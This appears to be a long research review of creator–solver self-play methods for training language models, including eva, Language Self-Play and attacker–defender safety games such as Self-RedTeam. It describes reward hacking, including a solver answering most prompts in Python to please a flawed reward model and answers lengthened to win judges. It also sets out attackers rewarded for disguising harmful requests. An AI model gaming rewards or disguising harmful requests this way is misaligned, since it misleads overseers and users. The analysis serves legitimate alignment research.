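The estimate misses any prompt on which the solver fails in the same way every time. Suppose the solver has to list every prime between 10,000 and 11,000, and all six attempts score about −1.0. If a correct list would score 2.0, the true regret is 3.0, but informativeness is close to zero, as it is for the guessing question. The creator therefore finds only the weaknesses that the solver sometimes overcomes. If the scores on a prompt follow a bell curve, the gap between the best and worst of six averages about 2.5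 standard deviations, so informativeness mainly measures how inconsistent the solver's scores are.

In the ICML version's description of the game, the creator moves first, choosing prompts while accounting for the solver's training on them. At equilibrium, the solver's worst-case regret is as small as possible. Like GPO's theorem, this result covers ideal players and doesn't explain why a creator would help a real solver.

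### How the creator produces a prompt

One round of the basic version begins with 10,000 prompts that the solver has already trained on. The solver answers each prompt six times, the reward model scores the answers, and the creator computes each prompt's gap. The creator then samples a quarter of the prompts, favoring those with wide gaps.

A language model then rewrites each of those 2,500 prompts four times, using templates from an existing method called Evol-Instruct. Some templates make a prompt harder by adding a constraint, requiring more depth, replacing general terms with specific ones or requiring more steps of reasoning. Another is for writing a new prompt inspired by the old one. Each rewrite starts from the previous one, so the fourth can differ greatly from the original. The new training set is 80 percent rewritten prompts and 20 percent originals.

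On its turn, the solver goes through ordinary preference training. It answers every prompt in the new set six times, and the best and worst answers become a preference pair for DPO or a similar method. GPO trains its solver by reinforcement learning, while eva also works with methods that need only pairs, which Ye and colleagues count as an advantage.

The eva paper includes one chain of rewrites. The original prompt asks for the code of a distributed transaction manager in C#, with pseudocode first. The first rewrite asks the model to "craft a suite of syntax" for the same thing, wording that few programmers would use. The fourth asks for a flowchart of a system for managing cloud services, followed by an implementation in Java. The creator measured the gap on the C# prompt, and eva relies on the assumption that a prompt four rewrites away will be about as useful.

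That assumption could fail, because a small edit can turn an answerable question into an unanswerable one. Ye and colleagues describe an earlier method for simulated environments that tested every edited environment and kept only those with high regret. The basic version of eva trains on its rewrites without such a test. For a trial with continuous training, Ye and colleagues wrote fuller instructions for the rewriting model, requiring new prompts that people can understand and answer. They also used a scorer to choose the best of several rewrites for complexity and quality.

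The creator in eva is therefore a scoring rule attached to a rewriting model. It receives no gradient updates, whereas GPO trains its creator by reinforcement learning. The reward model's scores influence which old prompts get rewritten, but the rewriting model isn't trained on which of its rewrites exposed a weakness. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the search less directed. It also removes the pressure that led other creators to converge on one successful attack.

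It isn't clear which model rewrote the prompts in the main experiments. The technical appendix lists two defaults, Gemini 1.5 Pro for models reached through an online service and Gemma-2-9B-it for models run locally. Gemma-2-9B-it was also the solver's starting model. If the much larger Gemini rewrote the prompts instead, Ye and colleagues' term "self-improvement" would be less accurate, even though the solver still wrote all its own answers.

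### Rewriting during training

A gap measured at the start of a round goes out of date as the solver improves. The online version of eva deals with this by rewriting prompts after every training step. Each step uses eight prompts. The creator takes the four with the highest informativeness, rewrites each four times, and adds the 16 results to a buffer that holds 3,200. The solver trains only on original prompts until the buffer fills, which takes 200 steps (the paper prints 400).

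After that, half of each batch comes from the original set and half from the buffer, where more informative prompts are more likely to be drawn. New rewrites replace the oldest ones and those the solver has trained on. Once the original prompts run out, all eight prompts in a batch come from the buffer. The creator then makes only two rewrites of each selected prompt, so every step uses eight prompts and adds eight.

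Changing these settings made little difference. Doubling the number of rewrites raised the results by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. Drawing a quarter or three quarters of each batch from the buffer worked about as well as drawing half in short runs and slightly worse in longer ones.

### Results on general instructions

The solver was Gemma-2-9B-it, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a varied collection written mostly by people. A reward model, ArmoRM-8B, scored the answers. The main test was Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts drawn from real users' questions to chatbots. A GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 and decides which is better. Gemma won 41.3 percent of these comparisons before the creator–solver training.

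In the basic experiments, the solver first trained on 10,000 human prompts and then trained for a second round on either eva's prompts or 10,000 new human ones. The table shows Arena-Hard win rates in percent for DPO and three related training methods.

| Training method | After first round | Second round, eva prompts | Second round, new human prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6 | 60.1 | 59.8 |
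| SPPO | 55.7 | 58.9 | 57.7 |
| SimPO | 52.3 | 60.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 54.8 | 60.3 | 57.2 |

The prompts that eva made from old ones worked at least as well as new human prompts with all four methods. The published results have no error bars, and the technical appendix gives a single random seed. With 500 test prompts, a win rate near 60 percent has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, if each prompt counts as one win or loss. The 8.5-point rise with DPO is much larger than that, but the 0.3-point lead over human prompts is too small to count as a real difference. For DPO, the experiment supports the claim that a developer can save money by extending an old prompt set instead of collecting a new one. It doesn't show that the creator found weaknesses that new human prompts would have missed.

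The online experiments used RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each sampled answer with the average of the others. Ye and colleagues report a rise from 52.6 to 62.4 percent with eva, but the first figure comes from training on 10,000 prompts and the second from training on 30,000, of which 20,000 were rewrites. When both runs used 10,000 training prompts, eva reached 57.3 percent, an advantage of 4.7 points. The table has no ordinary run on 30,000 human prompts, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gain comes from longer training. The comparison with the largest ordinary run still favors eva, which came within 0.3 points of that run's 62.7 percent using half as many training prompts and a sixth as many human ones.

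### What the selection rule contributes

Because eva does several things at once, Ye and colleagues repeated the DPO experiment with parts of eva changed. The table shows results after the second round, with MT-Bench again scored out of 10. AlpacaEval is a test of 805 instructions, and its win rates are given here as percentages adjusted for answer length.

| How the creator chose prompts | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
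|---|---|---|---|
| No second round | 51.6 | 8.66 | 55.01 |
| At random, then rewritten | 57.5 | 8.71 | 53.43 |
| Lowest mean score, then rewritten | 56.7 | 8.79 | 55.04 |
| Highest mean score, then rewritten | 58.5 | 8.76 | 55.01 |
| Highest variance, then rewritten | 54.8 | 8.66 | 54.58 |
| Narrowest gap, then rewritten | 52.3 | 8.64 | 53.84 |
| Widest gap, not rewritten | 55.3–56.1 | 8.68–8.69 | 54.11–54.22 |
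| Widest gap, then rewritten (eva) | 60.1 | 8.90 | 55.35 |

Rewriting randomly chosen prompts accounts for 5.9 of the 8.5 points that eva gains on Arena-Hard. That procedure involves no game, because the solver's performance doesn't affect what it trains on next. Choosing prompts by their gap adds the other 2.6 points. That difference is little more than one standard error, though eva also scores higher than random choice on the two other tests.

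Selecting prompts without rewriting them gave between 55.3 and 56.1 percent, depending on whether the creator sampled prompts with probability proportional to their gaps or took those with the widest gaps. These runs trained only on the selected subset, so both the smaller number of prompts and the lack of new ones may have lowered their results.

Prompts with narrow gaps were nearly useless, possibly because their preference labels are unreliable. In the invented batch, the Bradley–Terry formula gives an 88 percent chance that a person would prefer the best list of primes to the worst, but only a 55 percent chance for the best and worst answers to the guessing question. DPO learns which answer won but not by how much, so when the gap is narrow, it trains on a label that is close to random. Some of eva's benefit could therefore come from cleaner preference labels rather than better-chosen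 weaknesses. Ye and colleagues offer a related explanation, the contrastive curriculum hypothesis, which holds that methods like DPO learn faster and generalize better from prompts whose answers differ most.

The experiment also gives some evidence on GPO's objective, since one run favored prompts with the lowest mean score. That run reached 56.7 percent, worse than eva and about the same as random choice. But this is only a mild test of the objection to minimizing reward, because the creator was choosing among prompts that people had written. Most of those presumably have answers, so it could not drift towards impossible prompts as a creator trained to minimize reward could. The two objectives may also have favored similar prompts, since the category of prompt with the lowest average reward in UltraFeedback also had the widest gap.

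It is hard to explain why choosing prompts by variance did worse than choosing them at random, since variance and the gap measure nearly the same thing. Ye and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two measures and argue that prompts with the same variance can have very different gaps. With six scores per prompt, however, that difference is limited. The variance must lie between one twelfth and one quarter of the squared gap, so a prompt with twice another's gap must also have the larger variance.

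Selecting by variance concentrates on the most extreme prompts, because variance grows with the square of the gap. But a run that always chose the prompts with the widest gaps and then rewrote them reached 59.5 percent, so this concentration doesn't explain the poor result either. If both measures came from the same six answers, much of the 5.3-point difference between them is probably noise, and smaller differences in the table deserve at least as much caution.

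The rewriting method mattered about as much as the choice of prompts. Instructions that asked only for greater complexity gave 60.6 percent, and writing each variation independently gave 57.2 percent.

### Longer answers

A solver that has learned to exploit the reward model might write longer answers without making them better. The next table gives Arena-Hard win rates in percent and average answer lengths for runs with more rounds. Ye and colleagues give no unit for length, but it is presumably tokens. The model's answers averaged 544 before training. The first round of every run used human prompts.

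| Prompts per round | Round | Human prompts: win rate | Human prompts: length | eva: win rate | eva: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 51.6 | 651 | – | – |
| 10,000 | 2 | 59.8 | 718 | 60.1 | 733 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 61.2 | 802 | 62.0 | 787 |
| 10,000 | 4 | – | – | 62.2 | 774 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 53.2 | 625 | – | – |
| 20,000 | 2 | 47.0 | 601 | 59.5 | 826 |
| 20,000 | 3 | 46.8 | 564 | 60.0 | 817 |
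| 20,000 | 4 | – | – | 61.4 | 791 |

Answers became 35 percent longer between the starting model and the end of eva's first round, but more than half of that growth came from the earlier round on human prompts. After that earlier round, training on new human prompts lengthened answers almost as much as training on eva's prompts did. If length is a sign of reward hacking here, ordinary DPO against the same reward model shows that sign too.

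Answer length and win rate are closely correlated (0.92) across the 20 models for which Ye and colleagues report both. The five models whose average answer length was below 700 all won fewer than 54 percent of comparisons, and the other fifteen all won more than 57 percent. The runs with 20,000 human prompts, whose win rate dropped sharply after the first round, were also the ones whose answers got shorter.

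AlpacaEval is a more direct check because it reports win rates with and without an adjustment for length. With DPO, a second round of training on eva's prompts raised the unadjusted rate by 3.9 percentage points but the adjusted rate by only 0.3, so longer answers explain nearly the whole gain on that test. A second round on new human prompts raised the adjusted rate slightly more, by 0.7 points.

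Other results fit this explanation less well. With ORPO, the adjusted gain was 2.2 points, larger than the unadjusted gain of 1.4. In the online experiments, the adjusted rate rose from 54.2 percent for ordinary RLOO to 61.0 percent for the longest eva run. Among the models whose average answer length exceeded about 780, those with longer answers had slightly lower win rates on Arena-Hard, so the judge was not simply rewarding length.

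Longer answers may also be better. The rewriting templates call for extra constraints and more reasoning steps, and prompts with more requirements need longer replies. Arena-Hard's questions are also demanding, so a solver that learned to give fuller answers could deserve its higher score. Human ratings of answers with matched lengths would help separate a preference for length from a preference for substance.

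### Flat scores on tests with definite answers

Ye and colleagues also tested the solver on benchmarks that depend less on a judge's taste. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy fell from 24.56 percent after the first DPO round to 24.26 percent after eva. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, it fell from 34.76 to 34.15 percent. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, it rose from 52.63 to 53.03 percent. With SPPO as the training method, GSM8K and TruthfulQA scores each rose by about half a percentage point.

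Ye and colleagues reasonably take these numbers as a sign that eva does no damage, but the numbers are odd given the other results. The creator shifted its prompts towards math and coding over successive iterations, and the judge's MT-Bench ratings of the solver's math, coding and reasoning improved, yet the solver's accuracy on simple math problems stayed the same.

One explanation is that the solver learned to present its work more persuasively. Another is that the GSM8K test measured its ability poorly. An accuracy of 24 percent is low for an instruction-tuned model of this size, so the test may have marked correct answers wrong because of their format. Preference training also tends to change how a model uses its knowledge more than it adds to that knowledge, and a single round may be too little to raise or lower the score.

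The published examples support both readings. In one MT-Bench conversation, the user asks for the remainder when twice a certain number is divided by 4, and then by 5. The solver trained with ordinary DPO gets both wrong, and the one trained with eva gets both right. In another, the user asks for a program that finds the median of two sorted lists. The two solvers give nearly identical code with the same explanation of its speed, but the GPT-4 judge gives the ordinary solver 8 out of 10 and eva's solver 10. It criticizes only the ordinary solver's answer for not addressing the running time the user asked for.

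MT-Bench contains 160 ratings, so one such inconsistency barely changes the average, and it would take many in the same direction to produce eva's rise from 8.66 to 8.90. The paper still uses the example to illustrate improvement, even though the difference in score comes from the judge, not the solver.

### Shrinking gains and the assumption of a perfect reward model

With 10,000 prompts per round, eva's rounds added 8.5 points, then 1.9, then 0.2. These shrinking gains could be the first sign of the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured, but none of eva's win rates fell between rounds, and other kinds of training also bring diminishing returns.

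Ye and colleagues list four possible causes:

- Training pairs generated before a round begins become less useful as the solver changes.
- A model that has already trained for a long time may learn less readily.
- The prompts may have become too hard for the solver to produce a good answer.
- The reward model may score the new prompts less accurately because they differ from its training data.

They tested a remedy for the third. Before training, the solver rewrote its best answer to each prompt to improve its reasoning and detail while keeping a similar length. This raised eva's first-round win rate from 60.1 to 61.9 percent, with answers only about 1 percent longer. The solver's ability to produce good answers therefore seems to partly limit the results. The improvement also shows that a higher win rate doesn't always require much longer answers.

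The closest evidence for the fourth cause comes from experiments with other reward models. Replacing ArmoRM-8B with Skywork-RM-27B raised eva's Arena-Hard score from 60.1 to 60.3 percent and its adjusted AlpacaEval score from 55.35 to 56.12 percent, but lowered its MT-Bench score from 8.90 to 8.75. In the SPPO experiments, replacing a 0.4-billion-parameter reward model with an 8-billion-parameter one raised all three scores. Ye and colleagues conclude that eva gains more as reward models improve. However, the comparison doesn't include a second round of training on new human prompts with the better reward models, so these models may help ordinary training just as much.

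In eva, the same reward model determines which prompts to rewrite and which answers the solver should imitate. Ye and colleagues assume that this model is perfect and fixed. They describe the assumption as standard in industry, but warn that inaccurate rewards could reinforce biases or hallucinations. Unfamiliar prompts would require further training, which they leave to future work.

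## One model in both roles, and a solver that answered in Python

GPO trains a separate model as its creator, and eva does not train its creator. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model both to write prompts and to answer them. They call their system, developed at Meta, "data-free" because it needs no collection of training prompts. It still depends on a reward model trained on preference data and on a language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, that could already follow instructions.

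### Two roles for one set of weights

Kuba and colleagues make the model the creator, which they call the challenger, by instructing it to write one input for a given type of task. The input can be easy or hard, but it should stress-test the model that answers it. The instruction forbids requests for actions a language model can't perform. The same model then acts as the solver and answers the input without seeing that instruction.

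The creator has GPO's lowest-reward objective. Kuba and colleagues use one model for both roles because a second would need more memory and training two adversaries against each other is often unstable. They also point out that self-play works well in competitive games where both players choose from the same set of actions, as two language models do when they produce text. However, writing a hard question and answering it well are different skills, whereas both players in a game like Go need the same one.

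The training method adapts group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. If $V(q_i)$ is the mean reward of the answers to prompt $q_i$, and $V$ is the mean of those values over all the prompts in the batch, the two players' advantages are

$$A_{\mathrm{solver}}(q_i,a)=R(q_i,a)-V(q_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad A_{\mathrm{creator}}(q_i)=V-V(q_i)$$

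A positive advantage makes an answer or prompt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The table shows an example with two prompts and three invented scores for each, where $V=(0.6-1.0)/2=-0.2$.

| Prompt | Scores of three answers | Mean | Solver's advantages | Creator's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every prime number between 100 and 130 | 1.9, 0.4, −0.5 | 0.6 | 1.3, −0.2, −1.1 | −0.8 |
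| Which prime between 20 and 30 am I thinking of? | −0.9, −1.0, −1.1 | −1.0 | 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 0.8 |

The solver learns mostly from the request to list the primes, but the creator learns to write fewer prompts like that one and more like the guessing question. Standard GRPO also divides the solver's advantages by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores. This division would give the best evasion of the guessing question about as large an advantage as the best list of primes, so it helps that the published formulas leave it out.

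The system multiplies the creator's loss by a coefficient, adds the solver's loss, and takes one gradient step on the sum, so each step updates the parameters that both roles share.

### Fluent prompts and impossible ones

A KL penalty applies to the prompts as well as the answers. Without it, the creator could earn a high reward by writing gibberish, since no answer to gibberish is likely to score well. The penalty on a prompt $q$ is proportional to $\log\frac{\pi(q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)}$, where both probabilities are for the model acting as creator. Suppose the reference model would write a particular string of gibberish once in a billion attempts, and the creator learns to write it once in ten. The logarithm is then 18.4. If the creator instead learns to write, once in ten attempts, a sensible question that the reference model would write once in a thousand, the logarithm is only 4.6.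 Gibberish must therefore lower the solver's reward by much more than the sensible question does to be worth writing.

Kuba and colleagues consider this penalty essential. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) supports their reasoning, arguing that self-play alone would probably not keep a model's language human-like, even if the model first learned from human text. Because the reference model stays fixed, the penalty limits total drift, unlike GPO's penalty.

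But a prompt that the reference model rates as likely can still be impossible to answer. Kuba and colleagues publish three of the creator's prompts. After 500 training iterations, the creator wrote a prompt about how student-led projects differ between Montessori and traditional classrooms. After 1,000, its prompt was to build a working submarine that could dive to 100 meters using only a 12-liter scuba tank of air. After 1,500, it was to create a new programming language combining Python and Haskell in under 1,000 characters.

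The submarine prompt is fluent, but no language model can build a submarine, and the prompt begins "Follow these steps" without listing any. The creator's instruction forbids such requests, but the creator is rewarded for them if they lower the solver's score. The three examples fit Ye and colleagues' objection that a creator rewarded for low scores will drift towards impossible tasks, but they are too few to establish a trend, and the paper doesn't say how they were chosen.

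The solver warned that the submarine might be impossible, then designed one anyway. It said the pressure at 100 meters is about 1,000 times that at sea level, but it is actually about 11 times. Its hull would displace nearly four tonnes of water but weigh only 200 kilograms, so the submarine would float. The paper doesn't give the reward model's score for this answer. A low score could result from the impossible request or the solver's poor engineering, and the creator would earn the same reward either way.

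### The Python answers

In some experiments, the game eventually degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". Often, the solver answered most prompts in Python, even when code was clearly unhelpful. Such a solver might answer the question about Montessori classrooms with a short program.

This happened with reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2, an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, which Kuba and colleagues used for much of their development. They report that, for all the methods they tried, higher rewards from this model did not bring better AlpacaEval scores. They found a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, "very reliable" and used it for the published results.

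The reward model is the most likely source of the failure. It gave high scores to a format that had little to do with the questions, and the solver learned to produce that format. Bad prompts are a less likely explanation, because the solver used the same format for most of the prompts. The solver also didn't improve on AlpacaEval, which uses a different judge, and this is further evidence that the reward model was at fault.

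The researchers recognized the problem themselves, and the episode doesn't show that a creator helps to expose such errors, since this one had an incentive to avoid prompts on which Python answers scored well. The solver may have kept answering in Python because the reward model scored it highly on almost every prompt, or because the creator adapted too slowly.

The game may not have caused the problem either. "All methods" presumably includes ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed prompt set, which Kuba and colleagues used as a baseline. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes a similar collapse in early chat models, in which an over-optimized model repeated the word "Javascript". The creator could still have made the problem worse by writing prompts that the reward model was bad at judging.

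The paper doesn't report how often the solver answered in Python, how many runs were affected or why the reward model favored code. It also has no controlled comparison of the two reward models. They differ in size and training data, among other things, so we can't tell what made Skywork more reliable.

### A quality score for both players

To keep the game useful, Kuba and colleagues added a second score. The reference model reads each prompt and answer and gives one point for each of seven criteria. Two concern the prompt: whether the task is identifiable, and whether the instruction is clear, specific and well structured. The other five ask whether the answer

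- is understandable to the user
- addresses a significant part of the question
- covers the core of the question usefully and comprehensively
- is clear, concise, well organized and helpful
- has a form and style that the user will probably like.

A Python program in reply to a question about classrooms should lose most of the last five points.

The solver's reward for each answer becomes the reward model's score plus the quality score. If $V_Q(q)$ is the average quality score for a prompt, the two players' average rewards are

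$$\text{solver: } V(q)+V_Q(q)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{creator: } -V(q)+V_Q(q)$$

The game is no longer zero-sum because the two rewards add up to $2V_Q(q)$, which both players can increase by producing clear prompts with good answers.

Suppose the quality score in the earlier example averages 6 for the request to list the primes and 3 for the guessing question. The creator's rewards are then $-0.6+6=5.4$ and $1.0+3=4.0$. Its advantage is 0.7 for listing the primes and −0.7 for guessing, so training now favors the useful prompt.

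How well this works depends on the relative scale of the two scores, and the paper doesn't mention rescaling them. If the reward model's scores differed by tens of points, the seven-point quality score would have little influence. Kuba and colleagues say that with the quality score, training could continue "effectively, indefinitely", although the published examples stop at 1,500 iterations.

None of the criteria measures whether the answer is correct or whether the task is possible. The submarine prompt describes a recognizable task, and the solver's reply is neatly organized under headings, so the exchange could get most of the points despite its errors.

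### How independent is the quality score?

The quality judge is a frozen copy of the solver's starting model, so it can't become more lenient as the solver changes, but it has the same gaps in knowledge that the solver started with. The reward model in the published experiments, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, also comes from the Llama 3.2 family, so the creator, the solver and both graders are related. If the original Llama is wrong about water pressure, the graders may well miss that error.

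The reward model and the quality judge are related, but they can still disagree because the reward model learned from preference comparisons and the judge follows a written list. A trick that works on one may not work on the other. The quality score is therefore more useful for catching a strange format than for catching a factual mistake that both models share.

A shared style could also affect the scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that current reward models systematically reward or penalize answers depending on how closely they resemble the output of particular language models. It also found that biases involving length, overconfidence and sycophancy persist in five recent reward models. A judge from another model family would be a stronger check. Kuba and colleagues used one, OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only to evaluate the finished models.

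*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) warns that a judge trained on its own preferences may reinforce its biases. The system also rewards the creator for low scores, but it uses separate models for the creator, solver and judge. The judge trains on pairs of answers ranked by how they were produced, not by its own scores.

In half of these pairs, the solver's answer ranks above the creator's answer to the same prompt, because only the solver has trained to answer well. Chu and colleagues checked these rankings with Claude Opus 4.8, which ranked the solver's answer higher 87.9 percent of the time at first and about 66 percent later, as the prompts got harder. In the other half, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks ranks above one written in a single attempt. Claude's judgments matched only 21.1 percent of these rankings in the first iteration and 70 to 80 percent late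 in training.

Training the judge helped despite the poor early labels. The solver stopped improving after about three iterations with a frozen Skywork judge, but kept improving through the tenth with a trained one, finishing 4.44 points higher on open-ended tests and 1.66 points higher on tests with definite answers. Language Self-Play could not use the solver-versus-creator pairs because the same model would write both answers.

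### Results with and without the quality score

Kuba and colleagues compared the game with ordinary GRPO on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions. They also tested the game as a second stage, starting from the GRPO-trained model. The table gives each trained model's win rate, in percent, against the original Llama model on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Starting from Llama | Starting from the GRPO model |
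|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 40.9 | – |
| Zero-sum game | 40.1 | 40.0 |
| Game with quality score | 40.6 | 43.1 |

Ties are counted separately from wins and losses, so a win rate of 40 percent can still be an improvement. Kuba and colleagues assume that the original model would win, tie and lose against itself equally often, which gives a baseline of 33.3 percent. This baseline is probably a convention rather than a measurement, because they sampled answers with almost no randomness. The original model would usually give the same answer twice, so nearly every comparison with itself should be a tie.

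Without the tie rate, a win rate above one third doesn't prove that a model improved. The GRPO model won 40.9 percent of its comparisons with the original, so it won more often than it lost only if more than 18.2 percent were ties. The best model won 43.1 percent, so it would need more than 13.8 percent to be ties.

When training starts from Llama, the three methods' win rates are within 0.8 points of each other, or about six of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the differences are too small to rank the methods. The results do suggest that prompts the model writes can work about as well as an existing instruction set, at least with this reward model and test.

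In the second stage, the version with the quality score gained 2.2 points, while the zero-sum version lost 0.9. Kuba and colleagues take this as support for the quality score. The 3.1-point difference favors it, but comes from about 25 prompts and could be partly chance.

Most of the gain came from Vicuna, a group of 80 open-ended conversational prompts in AlpacaEval. The win rate there rose from 28.7 percent for the GRPO model to 36.3 percent with the zero-sum game and 46.3 percent with the quality score. The model trained with the quality score therefore had 14 more wins on Vicuna than the GRPO model. If every prompt counts equally in the overall result, it gained about 18 wins in total, so more than three quarters of the improvement came from a tenth of the test. Part of the Vicuna gain was a recovery, since the GRPO model was below the one-third baseline there.

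The quality-score version did worse on Koala, a set of prompts typical of chatbot users. Kuba and colleagues suggest that the creator's structured prompts prepared the solver well for Vicuna but poorly for Koala, and they call for more varied prompts. In the original abstract of *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, they claimed that self-play could improve models more effectively than training on data. The abstract of a later version drops that comparison and adds tests in mathematics and coding.

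### One model or two

Kuba and colleagues don't compare their shared model with separate models for the two roles, so their results don't show whether sharing helped. Evidence from other tasks mostly favors separate models. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of one model independently, one to write reasoning problems and the other to solve them. According to *SPADE* (2026), this worked better than a single-model version, although progress stopped after a few iterations.

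*Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, reports a much larger effect. Sharing parameters lowered average accuracy by 17.42 percentage points, to 30.42 percent. The paper proposes that the two roles' updates to the shared parameters conflict, because the creator must explore many kinds of task while the solver must act precisely. Tool use demands exact commands, so sharing could do less harm in general conversation. Safety training raises separate objections to a shared model.

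Language Self-Play also has no test in which the creator stops learning, which would show how much the adversarial game adds beyond simply generating prompts. In *Tool-R0*, freezing the creator reduced accuracy by 6.19 points. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025), which trains a creator, solver and judge, found a drop of about 2 percent when the creator was frozen.

Separate models don't guarantee large gains either. Chu and colleagues tested their three-model system on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the same model that Kuba and colleagues used. The average score on open-ended tests rose only from 16.97 to 17.32. With Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not yet had instruction training, it rose from 9.58 to 20.81. Llama may have gained little because its earlier instruction training left it less to learn from the game.

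## Attacker and defender models trained together for safety

GPO rewarded its solver only for safe answers, and Zheng and colleagues did not measure how often the solver refused harmless requests. Later safety systems add harmless requests to the game so the solver cannot win by refusing everything. They also update the two players more closely together. Papers on these systems call the creator the attacker and the solver the defender.

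*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus et al., Meta) introduced AdvGame, which uses separate models and a judge that compares answers in pairs. *MAGIC* (Wen, He et al., 2026) also uses separate models but updates them in turn. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes the largest system, an attacker that OpenAI trained against several defenders at once.

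| System | Models | What the attacker is rewarded for | Judge in training | Judge in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One for both roles | The opposite of the defender's reward | WildGuard | Mostly WildGuard, with other judges for automated attacks |
| AdvGame | Two, updated together | Making the defender mistake harmful requests for harmless ones, or the reverse | Qwen2.5-32B or Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o for the main tests |
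| MAGIC | Two, updated in turn | The opposite of the defender's reward | Qwen3Guard | Qwen3Guard for most tests |
| GPT-Red | One attacker, several defenders | A successful attack that obeys the rules | Programs and language models | Programs on several tests |

### A reward for answering harmless requests

A round of Self-RedTeam starts with a plain request from WildJailbreak, a public dataset of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. The attacker rewrites the request to make it harder to classify while keeping its intent, and the defender answers. Each model first writes reasoning that the other does not see. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter safety classifier, then labels whether the prompt is harmful and whether the answer is harmful or a refusal.

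The defender gains $h$ for a harmless answer and loses $h$ for a harmful one. It also gains $f$ for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses $f$ for answering a harmful prompt or refusing a harmless one.

| Prompt | Harmful answer | Refusal | Harmless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | $-h-f$ | $h+f$ | $h-f$ |
| Harmless | $-h+f$ | $h-f$ | $h+f$ |

The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, so it can win by drawing out a harmful answer or by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request. Half of the requests go straight to the defender, which keeps ordinary wording in the training data.

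The attacker also gets a bonus when WildGuard gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the original. Liu and colleagues added this bonus to keep a balanced mix of harmful and harmless prompts in training, which discourages the defender from refusing too often. But the attacker misses the bonus when a disguise fools WildGuard, so the bonus steers the attacker towards disguises that WildGuard can detect.

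### What the safety guarantee covers

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender gives a safe answer to every possible prompt. They assume a judge that scores answers from −1 to 1, gives every unsafe answer −1 and never scores a refusal below 0.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt. The attacker could send only that prompt, which would give the defender an average score of −1. No attacker strategy does better than the equilibrium one, so the equilibrium average must already be −1. But the defender could average at least 0 by refusing everything, so it was not playing its best strategy, as an equilibrium requires.

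"Safe" here means only that the judge scores the answer at least 0. Suppose the judge scores a refusal 0 but mistakenly scores a harmful answer 0.8. The equilibrium defender then gives the harmful answer rather than refusing, and that answer counts as safe under the theorem. The attacker has no incentive to expose the mistake, because its reward is higher on prompts where the defender scores badly. If the judge instead scores some refusals below 0, the proof fails, because refusing everything no longer guarantees a score of 0.

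Self-RedTeam's reward adds another condition, that $h$ must be larger than $f$, because a harmful answer to a prompt labeled harmless earns $-h+f$. If the two are equal, that answer scores 0, the same as a refusal, and would count as safe under the theorem. Liu and colleagues also note that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will reach one.

Wen and colleagues strengthen the guarantee for defenders that choose their answers at random, as language models usually do. A Nash equilibrium allows such a defender to sometimes give harmful answers to prompts the attacker never sends. Suppose the attacker's best prompt holds the defender to an average score of 0.5. On a different prompt, the defender gives an answer worth 1 four times in five and a harmful answer worth −1 one time in five, for an average of 0.6. The attacker never sends that prompt because the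 defender's average is higher there, so the defender gains nothing by fixing its answers to it.

MAGIC therefore aims for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives its best answer to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Every answer the defender might give then scores at least as well as a refusal, though this stronger theorem still depends on the judge's scores. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute this equilibrium exactly for a large language model, so MAGIC approximates it by training each player while the other stays fixed.

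Paulus and colleagues observe that the ideal defender's answer to a prompt doesn't depend on how the attacker behaves. As with GPO, the equilibrium therefore doesn't explain why an attacker would help.

### Results for one shared model

Liu and colleagues trained five models on 26,000 requests, half of them harmful. Four had already had safety training, and the fifth was a version of Llama altered to remove its refusals. The table gives results in percent before and after Self-RedTeam. The first two columns of results show attack success on disguised harmful requests, so lower is safer. The third shows how often the model answered harmless requests that looked harmful, and the last shows the win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length.

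| Model | WildJailbreak attacks | HarmBench attacks | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 26.5 → 17.8 | 99.2 → 96.6 | 21.1 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 27.8 → 16.1 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 13.1 → 6.4 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 36.9 → 38.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 25.9 → 14.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 24.7 → 21.4 |
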